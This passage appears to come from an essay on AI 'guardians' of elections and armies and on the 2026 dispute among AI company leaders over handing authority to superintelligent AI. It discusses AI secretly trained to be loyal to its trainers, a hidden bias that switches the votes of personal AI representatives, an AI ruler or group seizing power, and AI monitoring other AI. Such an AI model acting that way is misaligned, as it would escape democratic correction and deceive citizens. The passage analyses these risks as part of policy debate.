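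An error in the guardian's idea of a fair election would be especially hard to correct. If it wrongly treated a party that wants to replace it as a threat to democracy, it might bar the only candidates who would fix the mistake. Its designers could forbid it to interfere in any vote about its own replacement, but a usurper would then focus on rigging that vote. Limiting the guardian to elections therefore reduces the dilemma but doesn't resolve it. Most political mistakes would remain correctable, but mistakes about the electoral process might not.

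### Who would train the guardian

Whoever trained the guardian could make it secretly loyal to themselves, so a usurper would have more reason to infiltrate the training than to attack the army. AI companies currently choose the values of their own models. Obsolete describes a project in which Anthropic and a non-profit organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but Anthropic decided what to do with their answers. In February 2026, Amodei suggested that representative governments could eventually contribute to such principles, but said he would not do this yet because legislation is so slow.

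Slowness is a reasonable objection when a company needs to fix a commercial product within days. It is a weaker objection for an army's loyalties, because a country should not change them quickly and citizens cannot escape them by switching supplier. Opposition parties and courts, as well as the government, would need to inspect the training. They would need to start while armies were still mostly human, because the trainers might later be powerful enough to turn inspectors away.

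A country could also avoid relying on a single guardian. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argues that concentrated power is the greatest danger and that people should use different developers' AI systems to check one another. If three separately trained systems each controlled part of an army, a plotter who corrupted one would still face the other two. But the systems might disagree about who had won an election and fight each other, as forces loyal to two rival presidents did for months after Ivory Coast's disputed election of 2010. Naam says he would reconsider his preference for many AIs if he believed that one model alone could threaten human extinction.

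### AI that proposes but cannot impose

Goldstein and Salib discuss a superintelligence that could do millions of years of moral reflection in an hour. They would let it propose policies and defend them in public, but give it no special power to carry them out. They concede that it might struggle to persuade people and so make little difference.

They also give an example of how much confidence a benevolent ruler would require. In it, a small group with good morals would achieve 50% of the best possible future if it succeeded in seizing power, while a liberal society would certainly achieve 45%. If the group has a 20% chance of success and failure is worth nothing, trying to seize power would achieve only 10% of the best possible future on average. The group would need at least a 90% chance of success to match the liberal society. The same calculation applies to an AI ruler, and the required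 chance would be higher if failure meant a lasting tyranny.

This is a good argument against AI presidents, but it does not settle what to do about armies. An AI that can only make proposals cannot stop a general with obedient drones. The objection therefore applies less to Alexander's weakest proposal than to his stronger ones.

Personal AI representatives fall in between. Goldstein and Salib warn that if AI systems had votes of their own, whoever bought the most compute could buy an election. Giving each citizen one representative would avoid this, but a few companies might build them all. A hidden bias that switched the votes of one in fifty representatives on the winning side would reverse a vote that should end 51% to 49%, and few citizens would read enough legislation to notice.

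Zhou would reject even a perfectly honest AI ruler. He argues that people's wishes conflict, both with one another and within each person, so any permanent settlement creates permanent losers who are right to resist it. Alexander cares most about how well an AI serves people, while Zhou is closer to Pettit's view that even a kind master leaves people unfree.

### The dispute among AI company leaders

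Leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI in November 2026. In October, Dean Ball of OpenAI had told an audience at Harvard that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people agreed on this because it seemed inevitable, not because they thought it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option after superintelligence.

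On November 22, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Three days later, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions, an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and remarks by Amodei. In February he had said that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. He had also said they would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control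 and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report.

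Not everyone accepted the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But Axios's report and Amodei's denial could both be accurate, since Axios attributed the belief in a handover to some employees, and Amodei may disagree with them. The February remark is also compatible with Amodei's distinction if he meant tasks like driving.

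That distinction is clear for a car but less so for a government office. An AI that decides asylum claims from start to finish completes one task at a time, yet its decisions together amount to a country's asylum policy.

"Human control" is just as vague, because it also covers a president who orders drones to close parliament. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of Ball's lecture, reports that he was willing to restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. These remedies would keep humans in control, but control might rest with very few of them.

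### Whether any alternative is stable

In December 2026, Mowshowitz argued that every plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence is either worse than handing control to it or likely to fail. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He thinks most company leaders know that people do not want to hand over control, but that these leaders have no better plan. He would welcome a better plan.

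Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems and by keeping the trustworthy ones ahead of the rest. He accepts that the industry is not on course to achieve this. It would require limiting the pace of progress, and he does not know a good way to do that.

Mowshowitz's pessimism is most convincing if an intelligence explosion leaves people unable to understand what their AI systems are doing. If progress is slower, several governments and developers might be able to keep checking one another's systems for a long time.

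A ban on superintelligence would need guardians as well. One secret project could defeat it, so inspectors would have to succeed year after year. An authority strong enough to stop a great power from building superintelligence could also abuse that strength. But governments could amend or repeal a mistaken ban as long as the authority enforcing it still answered to them, which they could not do with an AI guardian that nobody can overrule.
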